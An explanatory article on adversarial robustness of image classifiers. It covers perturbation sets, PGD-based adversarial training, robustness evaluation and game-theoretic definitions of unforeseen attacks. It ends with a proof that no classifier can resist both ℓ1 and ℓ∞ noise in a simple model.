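# Robustness to Several Kinds of Adversarial Attack at Once, and to Attacks Not Anticipated in Training

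## What is a perturbation set, and how does adversarial training defend against one?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes a picture as an array of numbers and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network labels one photograph "Panda" but gives a different answer for a second that looks identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the change that most increased a network's prediction error and found that hardly perceptible changes were enough to make it misclassify images. The same change could also fool a second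 network trained on different data.

To defend a classifier, we first specify which altered inputs it should withstand. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains every altered version of an input $x$ that the attacker may submit, as well as $x$ itself. Many papers call it the threat model or the attack space. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it by a type and a strength, such as "$\ell_2$ noise" and "radius 0.5". The strength has to stay small enough that every member of the set has the same true label, because otherwise no classifier could be right on all of them.

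### Norm balls and other perturbation types

In most research, the attacker adds noise $\delta$ to an input $x$, producing $x + \delta$. The size of $\delta$, measured by a norm, must not exceed a radius $\varepsilon$. The three most common norms are the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, the $\ell_2$ norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute change. The set of all $\delta$ within the radius is called a "ball", although it is round only for the $\ell_2$ norm.

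In an image of four grey pixels with values between 0 and 1, the change $\delta = (0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$ has an $\ell_1$ norm of 0.7, an $\ell_2$ norm of $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.4. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 may use it. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.25 may not, because two pixels change by more than 0.25, but may change all four pixels by 0.25 at once. An $\ell_1$ radius of 0.5 rules out both changes but allows one pixel to change by 0.5. An $\ell_1$ limit therefore favours a few large changes, while an $\ell_\infty$ limit favours many small ones.

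The difference grows with the size of the image. An image in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of defences, sets the radii for this dataset at $8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. (Papers that keep pixel values between 0 and 255 write the $\ell_\infty$ radius as $\varepsilon = 8$.) Changing every number by $8/255$ gives a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ radius. The $\ell_2$ ball also permits changing a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so neither set contains the other.

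Small norm balls also exclude some changes that people barely notice. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, point out that shifting an image by one pixel can produce a large $\ell_2$ distance even though the picture looks the same. This observation led to several perturbation types outside the norm balls.

A simple perturbation set consists of rotations and translations of the image. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose only three numbers: an angle of up to 30 degrees, and a horizontal and a vertical shift, each up to roughly 10% of the image, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. These changes cut a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93% to 3%.

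StAdv, an attack by Xiao and colleagues, is more flexible because it gives each pixel of the new image its own small displacement. It takes the pixel's colour from the displaced position in the original, blending the four nearest pixels when that position falls between them. A penalty on differences between neighbouring displacements keeps the distortion smooth. The 2018 version has this penalty but no hard limit on displacement, so using StAdv to define a perturbation set requires adding one.

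Elastic distortion works on the same principle with the limit built in. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), the attacker picks a displacement of at most $\varepsilon$ in each direction at every pixel, smooths these displacements with a Gaussian blur, and then uses them to warp the image. The paper's JPEG attack uses the transform from the JPEG image format, which describes small patches by their frequencies instead of their pixels. It bounds the changes to those frequency coefficients in $\ell_\infty$ norm, so a change that is small in JPEG space can look quite unlike pixel noise.

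ReColor changes the colours of pixels but not their positions. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), the attacker chooses a single function from colours to colours and applies it to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour always change in the same way. A cap limits how much any colour can change, and a penalty encourages similar colours to change together. Because the change is uniform, it can be larger than pixel noise before people notice it. Used alone, ReColor reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 3.0%.

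### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the network's adjustable weights) that minimise the average loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label little probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, inserted the attacker into this problem, following a tradition in robust optimisation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald:

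$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

Here $y$ is the true label and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. In the inner problem, the attacker picks the member of $S(x)$ with the highest loss. In the outer problem, the defender trains a robust network by picking the parameters that make this worst loss small on average.

This objective is attractive because it isn't tied to known attack algorithms. If its value is close to zero, no input in the perturbation set $S(x)$ fools the network, whatever algorithm the attacker uses to search for one. This guarantee covers only inputs in $S(x)$, because the objective doesn't include any others.

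### Finding the worst input

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate the solution. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, repeatedly changes the input to raise the loss. Each step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel.

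Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, split each round into two parts, one of which is a "steepest" step. This is the step that raises the loss fastest for its length, so it depends on the norm used to measure length. If the gradient is $(0.3, -0.4, 0, 0)$ and the step size is $\alpha$, the steepest step under $\ell_2$ points along the gradient and is $\alpha(0.6, -0.8, 0, 0)$. Under $\ell_\infty$, each pixel may move by $\alpha$ regardless of how far the others move, so only the signs of the gradient matter and the step is $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0, 0)$. Under $\ell_1$, the whole step goes into the most sensitive pixel, giving $(0, -\alpha, 0, 0)$.

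The step may leave the permitted region, so PGD then projects $\delta$ onto the region, moving it to the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, this clips every coordinate of $\delta$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For an $\ell_2$ ball, it shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single $\ell_\infty$ step of size $\varepsilon$.

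PGD only approximates the maximum loss, because the loss has many local peaks and PGD can stop at any of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points in the $\ell_\infty$ ball around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They took this as evidence that methods using only gradients are unlikely to find much better attacks, but granted that isolated higher peaks could exist.

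That evidence does not extend to every perturbation type. For rotations and translations, Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss had so many local maxima that trying combinations on a grid beat gradient methods by a wide margin. Their grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles has 775 candidates. Such a search is feasible because there are only three parameters, and would not be with 3,072. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirmed that the grid works better, and found that a finer grid of 7,500 candidates lowered accuracy only slightly further. Kang and colleagues used PGD for elastic distortion, with 30 steps in training compared with 10 for their noise attacks, but even then were not confident that it had solved the maximization problem.

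### Updating the network

Adversarial training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of size 2 within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8 (on the 0–255 scale), so each network update needed seven extra gradient computations.

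It is not obvious that the second step makes sense. The altered image was the worst one for the old parameters, and changing the parameters may make a different image the worst. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result on functions defined as a maximum. Write $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta} g(\theta, \delta)$ for the worst-case loss on one image. If $g$ is smooth enough in $\theta$ and exactly one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

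$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

The defender can differentiate the loss with respect to $\theta$ while holding the worst perturbation fixed, because the attacker's response to a small enough change in $\theta$ has no first-order effect on the loss.

The conditions fail in practice because common network components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, have kinks where the derivative jumps, and because PGD returns a local peak rather than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues judged both problems harmless. They argued that the kinks occupy a negligible part of the space, and that a local peak is the true maximum over some smaller region, so training against it still makes progress in that region.

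Ties are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues also stated a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. A small case shows how the corollary can fail. Suppose two perturbations are equally damaging, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. A step against the first gradient, along $(-2, -1)$, lowers the first loss but raises the second, since $(-1)(-2) + (1)(-1) = 1$, so the worst-case loss goes up however small the step. A step along $(0, -1)$ would lower both.

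Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed a different update, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples to find a good direction, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10, networks trained this way gained robustness faster early in training, and the training was more stable. Yet ordinary PGD training did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation (a common rescaling layer), and the researchers say current theory cannot explain why. The case for adversarial training is therefore mainly empirical. The worst-case loss that PGD finds falls steadily during training, and the resulting networks resist attack.

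### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a wide network with ordinary training had 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon = 8$. Adversarial training raised the same architecture's robust accuracy to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points, to 87.3%.

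An image is strictly robust only if the network classifies every member of its perturbation set correctly, which is intractable to check in general. An attack may miss a misclassified member, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack can overstate it. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence that reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$, for pixel values between 0 and 1, when tested only with FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel by just 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label.

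Gradient masking is one common cause of such errors. A model's gradients are masked when they are zero, noisy or misleading, so that gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist within the set. For example, if a defence rounds its input to a few levels, a tiny change in a pixel has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot use it to choose a perturbation. Croce and colleagues excluded such classifiers from their benchmark, along with those that randomise their outputs or run an optimisation loop before producing one, because these defences often hamper the attack without adding much robustness.

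Training alone can also make a network look robust when it isn't. When Mądry and colleagues trained the wide network on FGSM examples, it scored 95.1% against FGSM, higher than its clean accuracy of 90.3%, but 0.0% against PGD with the same radius. They explain that FGSM generates a very restricted set of examples, which the network can learn to fit. After this training, the single gradient at the original image no longer showed where the damaging inputs were.

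AutoAttack is the field's standard precaution. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

- A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- The same method with a loss based on the gaps between logits, the scores a network gives each class before it turns them into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, whereas it can shrink the gradient of cross-entropy almost to nothing.
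- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the model, so masking them does not stop it.

AutoAttack needs no tuning for each defence, and Croce and colleagues found that it gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for almost every model they tested. Its result is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, and they accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence when these give a lower figure.

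Even a careful measurement of this kind covers only one perturbation set. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ noise of radius 0.5. It had 88.49% clean accuracy and kept 66.65% under AutoAttack at the radius it was trained for, so its success is unlikely to be due to a weak attack. They then counted an image as correct only if the network withstood both the original attack and a new one. Adding ReColor left accuracy almost unchanged at 66.52%. Doubling the $\ell_2$ radius cut it to 34.72%, and adding StAdv cut it to 0.76%.

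## How can a game describe a defender who anticipates only some attacks?

In the min-max objective, the defender trains on the same perturbation set, $S(x)$, that the attacker chooses from. The objective therefore cannot describe an attacker with options the defender did not prepare for, as with the CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy fell to 0.76% when the attacker could use StAdv as well as the $\ell_2$ noise from training. We need two sets, one for the attacks the attacker may use and one for those the defender knows about. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines a game that separates the two.

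### The moves

An attack in this game is a rule $P$ that takes an image, its true label and a classifier $h$, and returns the most damaging image in one perturbation set. Noise of $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 is one attack, and noise of $\ell_2$ radius 1 is another. The game has three steps:

1. The environment, which stands for whoever sets up the problem, fixes the set $K$ of attacks that can occur at test time. It also fixes the defender's knowledge set $K_{\text{learner}}$, which may not have more members than $K$, and a tolerance $\gamma$.
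2. The defender chooses a training algorithm and produces a classifier $h$, using information only about the attacks in $K_{\text{learner}}$.
3. The defender wins if $h$ does nearly as well against $K$ as any classifier could, and otherwise the attacker wins.

The winning condition is

$$\frac{\mathrm{err}(h;K)}{\min_{h^* \in \mathcal{H}} \mathrm{err}(h^*;K)} \le \gamma.$$

The numerator is the error rate of $h$ against the attacks in $K$. The denominator is the lowest error rate that any classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, the class available to the defender, can achieve against the same attacks. The attacker has no separate turn, because each attack is defined as the worst response to $h$ within its perturbation set.

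The restriction in step 2 applies to choosing a model as well as training it. If a defender trains ten networks on $\ell_2$ noise and keeps the one that does best against StAdv, then StAdv belongs in the knowledge set, even though it produced none of the training images.

Dividing by the best achievable error avoids penalizing the defender for attacks that no classifier could withstand. If the best classifier errs on 50% of images and the defender's errs on 60%, the ratio is 1.2. But a classifier with 8% error has a ratio of 1.6 when the best possible error is 5%, so the defender can lose with this classifier and win with the far less accurate one. The single-attack game that Dai and colleagues describe in *Position Paper* instead sets absolute limits, one on the error under attack and another on the error on unaltered images. Such limits are more useful for deciding whether to deploy a classifier,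 while the ratio is better for judging a training method.

Neither test is easy to carry out. Nobody knows the best achievable error for a large class of networks, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training a ResNet-18 directly on each attack. In practice, the tests also have to rely on a search such as PGD, so a defender who wins might lose if the search were better.

### Full, partial and no knowledge

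A defender with full knowledge has $K = K_{\text{learner}}$ and can train on exactly the attacks that will appear in the test. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used this setting in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise, then measured accuracy against the same two attacks.

With partial knowledge, the two sets differ but have at least one attack in common. For example, the attacker may make any change to an image that doesn't affect how a person would classify it. The defender can't write down all such changes, so it trains on a few kinds of small noise. Dai and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting for image classification, since attackers can still use the known attacks and will also develop new ones.

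When the defender has no knowledge of the attacker's methods, the set of attacks the defender anticipates and the set the attacker can use do not overlap. For example, the defender might prepare for imperceptible noise while the attacker uses patches, which change a small region of the image by any amount.

These labels depend on how one lists the attacks. Suppose the defender trains on $\ell_2$ noise of radius 0.50 and the attacker uses radius 0.51. If each list holds a single radius, the lists share no member and the defender has "no knowledge", although the attacker's radius is only 2% larger. If each list holds every radius up to its limit, the same defender has partial knowledge. *MultiRobustBench* itself applies the labels loosely. It lists a defence under partial knowledge that trains on LPIPS attacks, which limit a measure of perceived difference between images, because the tests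 used other attacks ($\ell_p$ noise, ReColor and StAdv). If those attacks make up $K$, the formal definition would label this no knowledge. How much the perturbation sets overlap is a better guide to the defender's knowledge than whether the lists share members.

*CyGym* (2025), a simulation framework for cybersecurity, similarly divides the attacker's actions into those the defender knows and zero-day attacks, which the defender doesn't know. It notes that conventional game models of security assume that both players know all of each other's options, which is not true of zero-days.

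### Counting errors under several attacks

The game leaves open how to combine the errors from several attacks into $\mathrm{err}(h;K)$, and the choice can change who wins. Take a test with 100 images. Attack A breaks 30 of them, attack B breaks 40, and 10 fall to both. Then 20 images fall only to A, 30 fall only to B, and 40 survive. There are four common ways to score this classifier:

- The expected error weights each attack by how often the defender thinks it will occur. With equal weights it is $(30 + 40)/2 = 35\%$. If A is nine times as likely as B, it is 31%.
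- The worst single attack gives $\max_P \mathrm{err}(h;P) = 40\%$, the error under B.
- Per-attack thresholds keep the two figures apart. With a limit of 35% for each attack, the defender passes on A, fails on B, and so loses the game.
- The union error lets the attacker choose the worst attack for each image separately. It counts every image that at least one attack breaks, which gives $20 + 30 + 10 = 60\%$.

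Each score corresponds to a different attacker. The expected error corresponds to one who picks an attack without regard to the classifier. The error under the worst single attack corresponds to one who studies the classifier but must use the same attack on every image. The union error corresponds to one who can try every attack on each image and keep any that works.

The union error is never below the worst single-attack error, which is never below the average. But it can't be calculated from the single-attack errors alone. With the same 30 failures under A and 40 under B, the union error would be 40% if B succeeded on every image that A did, and 70% if no image failed under both. So if a paper reports accuracy only for each attack separately, readers can't calculate the union accuracy.

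*MultiRobustBench* and *Position Paper* use "worst case" to mean different things. In *MultiRobustBench*, the "worst case" error is the error under the single worst attack, which is 40% in the example. In *Position Paper*, the "worst case over attacks" is the union error, which is 60%.

Tramèr and Boneh consider the average the clearest measure of trade-offs between perturbation types, but find the union error more natural for security, since an attacker who can use both A and B will try B if A fails. Dai and colleagues object that one very hard attack can dominate the union. On a ten-class dataset, if no model can beat random guessing against one of the attacks, every defence has a union accuracy of about 10% at most, and the measure hardly distinguishes between them. This is a good reason to rank training methods another way, such as by comparing the accuracy against each attack with the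 best achievable for that attack. The union error still works as a measure of risk, because a classifier with that weakness is easy to fool.

Dai and colleagues present per-attack thresholds as a way to model robustness to the union while controlling the trade-off between attacks. But the thresholds give only a loose guarantee. A classifier could meet limits of 30% for A and 40% for B and still have a union error of 70%. Separate limits alone guarantee a union error of at most 40% only if they add up to no more than 40%.

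All four scores let the attacker use only one attack on any given image. An attacker who mixes or stacks attacks can sometimes cause a higher error rate than the union error.

### Two familiar problems as special cases

If $K$ contains one attack and the defender knows it, the game reduces to the setting of ordinary adversarial training. If $K$ contains several attacks and the defender knows them all, it becomes the problem of resisting a known union. Scored by the union error, this is again a min-max problem. Write $S_1(x), \dots, S_n(x)$ for the perturbation sets of the $n$ attacks. Choosing the worst attack and then the worst image in its set gives the same result as choosing the worst image from all the sets together:

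$$\max_i \; \max_{x' \in S_i(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;=\; \max_{x' \in S_1(x) \cup \dots \cup S_n(x)} L(\theta, x', y).$$

When the union is known, the defender thus has the original objective with a larger perturbation set. The average error can't be written this way, because it sums $n$ separate maxima instead of taking one. The problem also doesn't reduce this way when $K$ and $K_{\text{learner}}$ differ, because the defender can't maximise over a set without a description of it.

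### What makes an attack unforeseen?

Kang and colleagues introduced the phrase "unforeseen attack" in 2019, when they used distortions such as snow and fog to test networks trained on $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ noise. Later papers applied the phrase to any attack absent from training, including some weaker than the training attack. Sihui Dai and various co-authors then tried to define it precisely, but their definitions don't agree.

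In 2022, Dai and colleagues called an attacker unforeseen if the target set (the attacker's perturbation set) strictly contains the source set (the one used in training) for almost every input. If the target lies inside the source, the attacker is foreseen. This definition is useful because the loss on the target can never be lower than the loss on the source, so the gap between them measures how much the attacker's extra options increase the loss. But the definition doesn't classify the many pairs of sets that overlap without either containing the other. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by scoring each network against the training attack and the new one together, which in effect adds the source set to the target.

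*MultiRobustBench* uses the term "knowledge mismatch" more broadly, for any case where $K \neq K_{\text{learner}}$, including those where the attacker is weaker than the defender expected. It treats unforeseen attacks as part of the partial-knowledge case.

In *Position Paper*, Dai and colleagues compared perturbations instead of lists of attacks. They took the union of all the perturbation sets the defender knows, and the union of all those the attacker knows. The attack is unforeseen if, for some input, the attacker's union contains a perturbation that the defender's does not. A revised version, *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), changed the formula so that the defender's union must lie strictly inside the attacker's for some input. Its verbal description still requires only that the attacker know perturbations that the defender does not.

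Suppose a defender trains on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ noise of radius 0.5. The table applies each definition to four possible attackers.

| Attacker uses | Strict superset (2022) | Knowledge mismatch (2023) | Outside the defender's union (2024) | Strictly larger union (2024, revised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.25 | No | Yes | No | No |
| $\ell_2$, radius 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
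| $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| $\ell_2$, radius 0.5, and $\ell_\infty$, radius 8/255 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions disagree most clearly about an attacker who uses only $\ell_\infty$ noise. Neither ball contains the other, so this attacker has many perturbations that the defender never considered but lacks some that the defender did. The 2022 definition and the revised 2024 formula exclude the attacker because of the missing perturbations. This is strange from a security point of view, because removing the $\ell_2$ attack from the last row makes the attacker weaker but no less surprising. The original 2024 definition handles all four cases sensibly. It includes every attacker with something new and excludes one who only uses less noise than the defender expected. However, it doesn't measure how much is new, so an attacker with radius 0.51 qualifies just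 as one using StAdv does.

### The cost of moving first

Researchers described classifiers and their adversaries as players in a game well before adversarial training of deep networks. *Strategic Classification* (2015) traces the idea through work on spam and intrusion detection. Early models were zero-sum, meaning one player's loss is the other's gain. Later ones included Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding.

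Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the spam filter the leader and the spammer the follower. They also considered a game with simultaneous moves, but its solution protects the filter only if the spammer acts rationally, the equilibrium is unique, and the spammer has no information about the filter. A spammer who sends test messages to see what gets through breaks the last condition. They found the reverse order even less plausible, because spammers would have to announce how they will change their messages before anyone builds the filter. *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) also makes the learner the leader, because it models cases where the learner is likely to publish the classifier.

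Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain why it matters so much who moves first. If the attacker moves first, the attack cannot depend on the defender's model, so it produces a fixed distribution of inputs. The defender can then train a new model on samples from that distribution or build a detector for them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can adapt to whatever model or detector the defender uses. Several published detectors worked against fixed attacks but failed against attackers who took the detector into account.

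An invented example separates the cost of moving first from the cost of not knowing. Suppose the defender can choose among three classifiers:

| Classifier | Error under attack A | Error under attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist in A | 5% | 60% |
| Specialist in B | 60% | 5% |
| Compromise | 20% | 20% |

If the attacker has to commit to A or B first, the defender picks the matching specialist and has 5% error. If the defender goes first and knows about both attacks, the best choice is the compromise, with 20% error. If the defender goes first and knows only about A, the specialist in A looks best, the attacker uses B, and the error is 60%. Moving first costs this defender 15 percentage points, and not knowing about B costs another 40. (Picking one of the two specialists at random would not help here. An even mix has 32.5% error against either attack, so it would pay only if the compromise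 were worse than that and the attacker could not see which specialist came up.)

The ratio in the game of Dai and colleagues measures only the increase in error that comes from not knowing the attacks. It divides the defender's error by the error of the best fixed classifier against both attacks, here 20%, which already includes the disadvantage of going first. The uninformed defender has a ratio of $60/20 = 3$, while the informed one has a ratio of 1 and wins at any tolerance of 1 or more.

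### What the game leaves out

The attacker in this game can make any perturbation inside the permitted set without penalty, but none outside it. In Brückner and Scheffer's game, a spammer instead minimises the sum of the loss from how the filter labels the messages and a penalty proportional to the average squared distance between the original and altered messages. The filter's designer minimises the filter's own loss, given that response. This allows for the fact that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the same as wanting the lowest possible spam detection rate. A defender who always assumes the most harmful response may be too pessimistic and choose a worse filter than necessary.

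Modeling the attacker's motives more realistically requires more information about the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the 2011 game assumes the defender has perfect information about the adversary's costs and available actions. The game therefore can't represent an attack that the defender hasn't thought of, as knowledge sets can.

The game also ends after one round. A defender who loses can only start again with a different algorithm and gets no credit for a quick repair. Later versions, such as the one in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), index the knowledge set by time so that it can grow.

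The game's most serious omission is that it doesn't explain where $K$ comes from. The environment supplies $K$ in the game, but in practice a researcher has to choose it, and Dai and colleagues concede that the field has no good formulation of the attacks a classifier ought to withstand. No classifier can do well if $K$ is too broad, and a win means little if $K$ is too narrow.

Gilmer and colleagues argued that most defence papers studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. They gave the example of someone who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. This person can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight. Small norm balls exclude nearly all of these changes. Other attackers don't start from a given image and can submit anything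 that doesn't look suspicious to a person. A perturbation set $S(x)$ can't represent these attackers properly, because it requires the input to stay close to an original $x$.

Learning theorists have tried to weaken the assumption that someone can specify the perturbation set exactly. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) examines what a learner can achieve when it doesn't explicitly know the set but has some access to it, such as by consulting the attacker during training. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner study the intermediate case where the learner knows a class of candidate sets, and improve on earlier results for completely unknown sets.

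Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, studies a repeated version of the problem. In each round, the adversary shows the learner an altered input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary then reveals the original input and the true label. The learner doesn't know the perturbation set but knows a finite family that contains it. Ashkezari proves upper bounds that grow only logarithmically with the family's size, so a defender can consider a very long list of possible attackers. However, the list has to include the real attacker, and the learner needs to see the original input and the true label after each attack, which deployed classifiers usually don't get.

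## Why is it hard to resist several perturbation types, or mixtures of them, at once?

When the defender knows every attack in a union, training is the original min-max problem with a larger perturbation set, but it may be impossible to achieve a low worst-case loss. Tramèr and Boneh proved that in a simple statistical model no classifier can resist both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise. They also trained image classifiers against several attacks together, and these networks lost much less accuracy than one might expect from the model.

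### One strong feature and many weak ones

The model comes from Tsipras and colleagues' work on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It has two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is a list of numerical features. The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. The weak features $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. A single weak feature predicts $y$ only slightly better than chance, but the sum of many is reliable because its mean grows faster than its standard deviation as features are added.

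Suppose there are 400 weak features with $\eta = 0.1$ and a strong feature that is right 95% of the time. For an input with label $+1$, the sum of the weak features has mean $400 \times 0.1 = 40$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{400} = 20$. A classifier that uses the sign of this sum is wrong only when the sum falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, so its clean accuracy is about 97.7%.

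An attacker with $\ell_1$ noise of size 2 can lower the sum by only 2, which leaves accuracy at 97.1%. But an attacker with $\ell_\infty$ noise of size 0.2 can lower all 400 features by 0.2, which shifts the mean of the sum from 40 to $-40$ and reduces accuracy to 2.3%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has the opposite weakness. Noise of 0.2 can't change the sign of a feature that is always $+1$ or $-1$, so accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ attack stays at 95%. The $\ell_1$ attacker can use the whole budget of 2 on this one feature and turn $+1$ into $-1$, which reduces accuracy to 0%.

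| Classifier | Clean | $\ell_1$ noise of size 2 | $\ell_\infty$ noise of size 0.2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 97.1% | 2.3% | 49.7% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 0% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Always answers $+1$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the norm. The attacker needs noise of size 80 in $\ell_1$ norm, but only 0.2 in $\ell_\infty$ norm, to make all the weak features look as they would for the other class. Doing the same to the strong feature takes noise of size 2 in either norm. Tramèr and Boneh extend the argument to any two different norms $\ell_p$ and $\ell_q$ with $1/p + 1/q = 1$, such as $\ell_{1.5}$ and $\ell_3$.

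### Why no classifier resists both

The theorem shows that no classifier can resist both attacks by combining the two kinds of feature. If the attacks are $\ell_\infty$ noise of size $2\eta$ and $\ell_1$ noise of size 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2, which is no better than always answering $+1$. Union accuracy never exceeds average accuracy, so it can't exceed 50% either.

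The proof uses one simple attack of each kind. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker shifts every weak feature by $2\eta$ towards the wrong class, which makes these features look exactly like those of the other class, and leaves the strong feature unchanged. The $\ell_1$ attacker reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones unchanged.

Suppose the classifier receives an input whose strong feature points to $+1$ and whose weak features point to $-1$. It could be a $+1$ input after the $\ell_\infty$ attack or a $-1$ input after the $\ell_1$ attack. The attacked inputs have the same distribution in both cases, so any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

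To make this precise, let $p_{+-}$ be the probability that the classifier answers $+1$ when the strong feature follows the distribution for $+1$ and the weak features follow the one for $-1$. Let $p_{-+}$ be the probability that it answers $+1$ in the reverse case. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\mathrm{acc}_\infty = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{+-} - p_{-+}), \qquad \mathrm{acc}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + p_{-+} - p_{+-}).$$

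These add up to 1, so their average is 50%. The attacks depend only on the label and the input, not on the classifier, so a larger network or more training data would not help. An attacker who did study the classifier could only lower its accuracy further.

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types *mutually exclusive* when no classifier has a non-trivial average error against both. Formally, every classifier must have an average error of at least $1/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. With two classes, this is the error of random guessing. With ten classes, it is 10%, whereas random guessing has an error of 90%, so the definition suits only two-class problems.

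### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

A second theorem replaces the $\ell_1$ noise with rotations and translations. The features lie on a grid, like pixels, and the strong feature has a normal distribution with mean $y$, so that its exact value doesn't identify it. The weak features all have the same distribution, so a rotation or translation can help the attacker only by moving the strong feature to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction allow $7 \times 7 = 49$ positions.

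This attacker doesn't alter any values, but can swap the strong feature with a weak one whose value happens to resemble a strong feature of the wrong class. Having more positions to choose from makes a convincing substitute easier to find. By the theorem, every classifier has an average error of at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$ against such swaps and $\ell_\infty$ noise of size $2\eta$, so the best possible average accuracy approaches chance as $N$ grows.

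Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically for $N = 49$ and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has less than 10% error against the noise, and another, which ignores all 49 positions, has less than 10% error against the moves, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

### From the model to real images

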